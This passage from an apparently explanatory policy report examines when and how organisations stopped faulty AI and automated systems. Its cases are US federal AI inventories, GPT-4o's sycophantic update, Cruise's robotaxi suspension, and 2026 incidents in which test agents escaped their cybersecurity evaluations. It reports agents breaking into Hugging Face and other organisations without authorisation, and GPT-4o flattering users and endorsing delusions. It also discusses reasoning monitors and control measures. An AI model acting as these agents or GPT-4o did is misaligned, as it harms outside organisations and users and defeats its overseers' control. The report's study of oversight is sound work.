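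Disputes over which uses count as high-impact continued after the deadline. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Pre-employment screening is on M-25-21's list, so the advice depends on the difference between supporting a decision and being a principal basis for it. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general called for better classification, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports.

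FedScoop found only one waiver, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had labelled the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it did not need a waiver. Most agencies' inventories don't mention waivers. Those agencies may have none, but M-25-21 requires agencies with no waivers to say so publicly.

Auditors have not filled the gap. A 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. The report did not count how many systems follow the guidance.

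If OMB keeps the same form, the next inventory will add only a little information about withdrawn systems. Under the 2025 instructions, an agency reports a retired use once and can then leave it out. The form does not ask why the use ended, so a system stopped for lack of safeguards would look the same as one whose contract had run out. The questions about safeguards apply only to uses labeled both fully deployed and high-impact, so a system drops out of the compliance data as soon as it loses either label.

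### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, with possible risks to mental health.

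Before each release, experts chat with OpenAI's new version to see how it behaves, and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. However, the automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to prefer the new version. None of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against the experts' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

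The trial measured whether users liked the answers. People often like flattery, so the trial could not have settled the matter, however many people took part. This was again a problem of construct validity. The training had a similar flaw, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's ChatGPT update reached all users by Friday 25 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

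OpenAI had an unusually good fallback. The old version had been serving the same users a week earlier, so switching back created few new risks and nobody lost access to ChatGPT. The clinic's fallback would be harder to arrange because it would have to find another nurse.

OpenAI changed its process for later updates but did not publish a test that the withdrawn update would have to pass before it could return. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative. This last rule gives testers' doubts more weight, but someone at OpenAI still has to decide how many testers must have doubts before a launch is blocked. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, likened OpenAI's account of the episode to a good report on a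 service outage.

### Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. The state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether the cars could drive without a human, and the state Public Utilities Commission decided whether Cruise could charge for rides. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted to allow paid driverless rides across the city at all hours. City officials had objected, and the fire department had logged 55 cases that year of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews.

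A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The remaining cars operated as before. The clinic might use the same kind of restriction.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and began its normal safety procedure of pulling out of traffic. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

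Pulling over is a sensible safe state for most faults in a driverless car, but here it caused part of the injury because the software had misjudged what had happened. Driving more miles before release would probably not have revealed this fault. Cruise estimated in its recall notice that a similar crash might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human. Even at the higher rate, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was only about 39%. Engineers were more likely to find the fault by asking what the car would do with a person trapped beneath it.

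Cruise met the DMV the next day. The department later said the company had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Cruise commissioned a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which concluded in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of the video. The review also concluded that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but did not point it out. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them.

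The DMV obtained the full video ten days after that meeting. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a human at the wheel. Passengers could still use other taxis, buses and Waymo's robotaxis, so the city lost little from the suspension. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states too, and in November it recalled 950 cars to correct their software.

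The suspension had no end date. The DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement, but the company never got its driverless permits back. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and it cut about a quarter of its staff the following month. In 2024 it paid penalties to the state commission and the federal road safety agency, and admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. Cruise resumed some driving that year with humans at the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

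### AI agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left a cybersecurity test and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies were testing how well their models could attack computers and had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards that protect customers, so the tests were safe only if the agents stayed inside them.

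OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first warning to late May, when an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal service. The people leading that response did not know how significant their colleagues' observations in May were. They repaired the service and restarted the tests.

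Over the next two weeks agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests that day. They connected the alert to the attack on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It then quarantined the model mainly responsible, an internal one it had never meant to release, and delayed its largest training runs.

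No customer lost a service when OpenAI stopped the test, so the company lost mainly research time. Unlike the clinic, a developer that stops a test does not make anyone outside the company wait, so it can justify stopping on much weaker evidence. OpenAI still took about eight weeks to stop after the first warning sign.

To restart, OpenAI required monitors to read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model used tools in training or tests. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its test computers and promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. By 26 August, some work was slowly resuming.

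OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, when it saw signs that a model had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had entered the systems of three organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two it had made contact with by then had not noticed anything.

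Six of the 141,006 runs were involved. A reviewer reading 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic needed either an automatic search of every run or a real-time alarm to detect them.

Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and its own tests briefly. Anthropic had also suspended some riskier training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By 31 August, both the outside and internal tests had resumed with new controls, including software meant to detect trouble in real time.

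In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the main problem was how the tests were set up, not how the models behaved. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that by the end of August, Anthropic also blamed the models for reasoning their way to convenient conclusions and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

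The difference matters for the decision to resume because a company can correct a faulty test environment in days and verify the fix, while showing that a model will no longer reason its way into an attack is much harder. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has added tests aimed at the behaviour but still considers the most worrying behaviour hard to identify in advance.

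A separate case suggests that sealing off the tests would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. The institute found no resulting harm.

### The European Commission's response

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, days after the two disclosures. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into both companies. Its AI Office had sent them requests for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

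The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to unnamed people quoted by Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not ordered either company to stop anything, and the companies themselves decided on every suspension so far.

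*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. The exemption seems to fit OpenAI's internal model fairly well, but it fits less well where an agent was running on a model the company already sold. The argument for the Commission is that a provider of powerful models must assess and reduce their risks, and that letting a test reach other people's computers is evidence that it failed to do so.

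If the exemption does cover these incidents, the Act would apply least when developers know least about a model and have switched off its safeguards. But if the Commission's powers are read broadly, developers might run fewer dangerous tests or disclose less about them. Anthropic looked for its incidents voluntarily and may now face an investigation because it published what it found.

### What made people stop

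| Case | First warning | What prompted the stop | Time to the stop | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update | Testers' unease before release | Users' complaints | 3 days after full release | The previous version |
| Cruise | Complaints from city officials | Full video of the crash | 22 days after the crash | Taxis, buses and Waymo |
| OpenAI's agents | Signs that staff saw in late May | A security alert | About eight weeks after those signs | None needed |
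| Anthropic's agents | Nobody noticed one | OpenAI's disclosure | About three months after the first incident | None needed |

None of the four stops was triggered by a numerical threshold set in advance. Cruise's suspension came closest to following a written rule, because California's regulations already allowed the DMV to suspend a permit immediately if cars were unsafe or a company misrepresented safety information. But the regulations did not specify how many accidents were too many, so the DMV still had to use its judgement.

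Outside pressure mattered in three of the cases. Users complained about GPT-4o, a regulator stopped Cruise, and a competitor's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its records. OpenAI's alert was internal, though Hugging Face had gone public first. The federal rule instead set a date in advance. When that date came, the public record showed only a few stops and several missing reports.

The times in the table depend heavily on which event they are measured from. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped their tests on the day that the people in charge recognised the problem. Nearly all the delay came earlier, while the evidence was with staff who did not see its importance or in records that nobody had read. A rule that sent the observations of late May to someone with the power to stop the tests could have saved weeks, while a faster shutdown switch would have saved almost no time.

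OpenAI's documented procedures caught the GPT-4o fault in the sense that its testers noticed something, but the company had no rule for what to do when testers' impressions conflicted with the metrics. Cruise had a procedure for reporting crashes to regulators, but that procedure relied on the company to be frank.

OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of models in much of its other work, but it did not monitor the agents' reasoning in these tests, so this safeguard could not have alerted staff. The company calculates that its current monitors would have done so more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is probably optimistic, because it had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

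### Whether frameworks reduce harm

No published study appears to have measured whether organisations that adopt an AI risk management framework later have fewer incidents. Ratings of developers' frameworks measure what companies promise, and the federal inventories record whether agencies have completed the paperwork.

The cases in this section cannot show whether risk management frameworks reduce harm. They became public because something went wrong, so they include no examples of a framework preventing harm. They also have no comparison group. OpenAI and Anthropic both had frameworks and incidents, but nobody knows how many incidents they would have had without the frameworks.

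A simple count of incidents could make a safer company look less safe, because careful organisations find more of their own mistakes. Suppose a framework halves a company's serious incidents from ten a year to five, and also raises the share that the company notices from 30% to 80%. The company would then report four incidents a year instead of three, even though fewer had occurred. Anthropic found its three incidents only by searching 141,006 runs, and a developer that never searched would have reported none.

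A fair study would also have to be large. Suppose one high-impact system in 50 causes a serious incident each year, and a framework cuts that to one in 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 systems with the framework and 2,300 without it for a year. The US federal inventory lists 445 high-impact systems in total.

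Such studies in other fields have had mixed results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) followed eight hospitals that introduced a checklist for operations. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared 101 hospitals before and after they introduced the checklists that the province required. Deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily have been chance. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered and trained their staff, so one plausible explanation is that many in Ontario filled in the checklist without changing how they worked.

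The evidence for inspections is stronger. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied workplaces that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection. Injuries at these workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that inspectors had not visited. Careful companies may be the first to adopt a framework, which would bias a comparison between adopters and other companies. Random selection avoids this problem because companies don't choose whether they are inspected.

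Factories and operating theatres differ from AI systems, whose behaviour can change with each update, so neither result applies directly to AI. But OMB could run a similar study by choosing high-impact systems at random for outside inspection and comparing them with the rest over several years. It would first have to add questions about errors, complaints and incidents to its inventory, because the 2025 form has a question about whether an agency monitors a system for harm but none about what the monitoring found.
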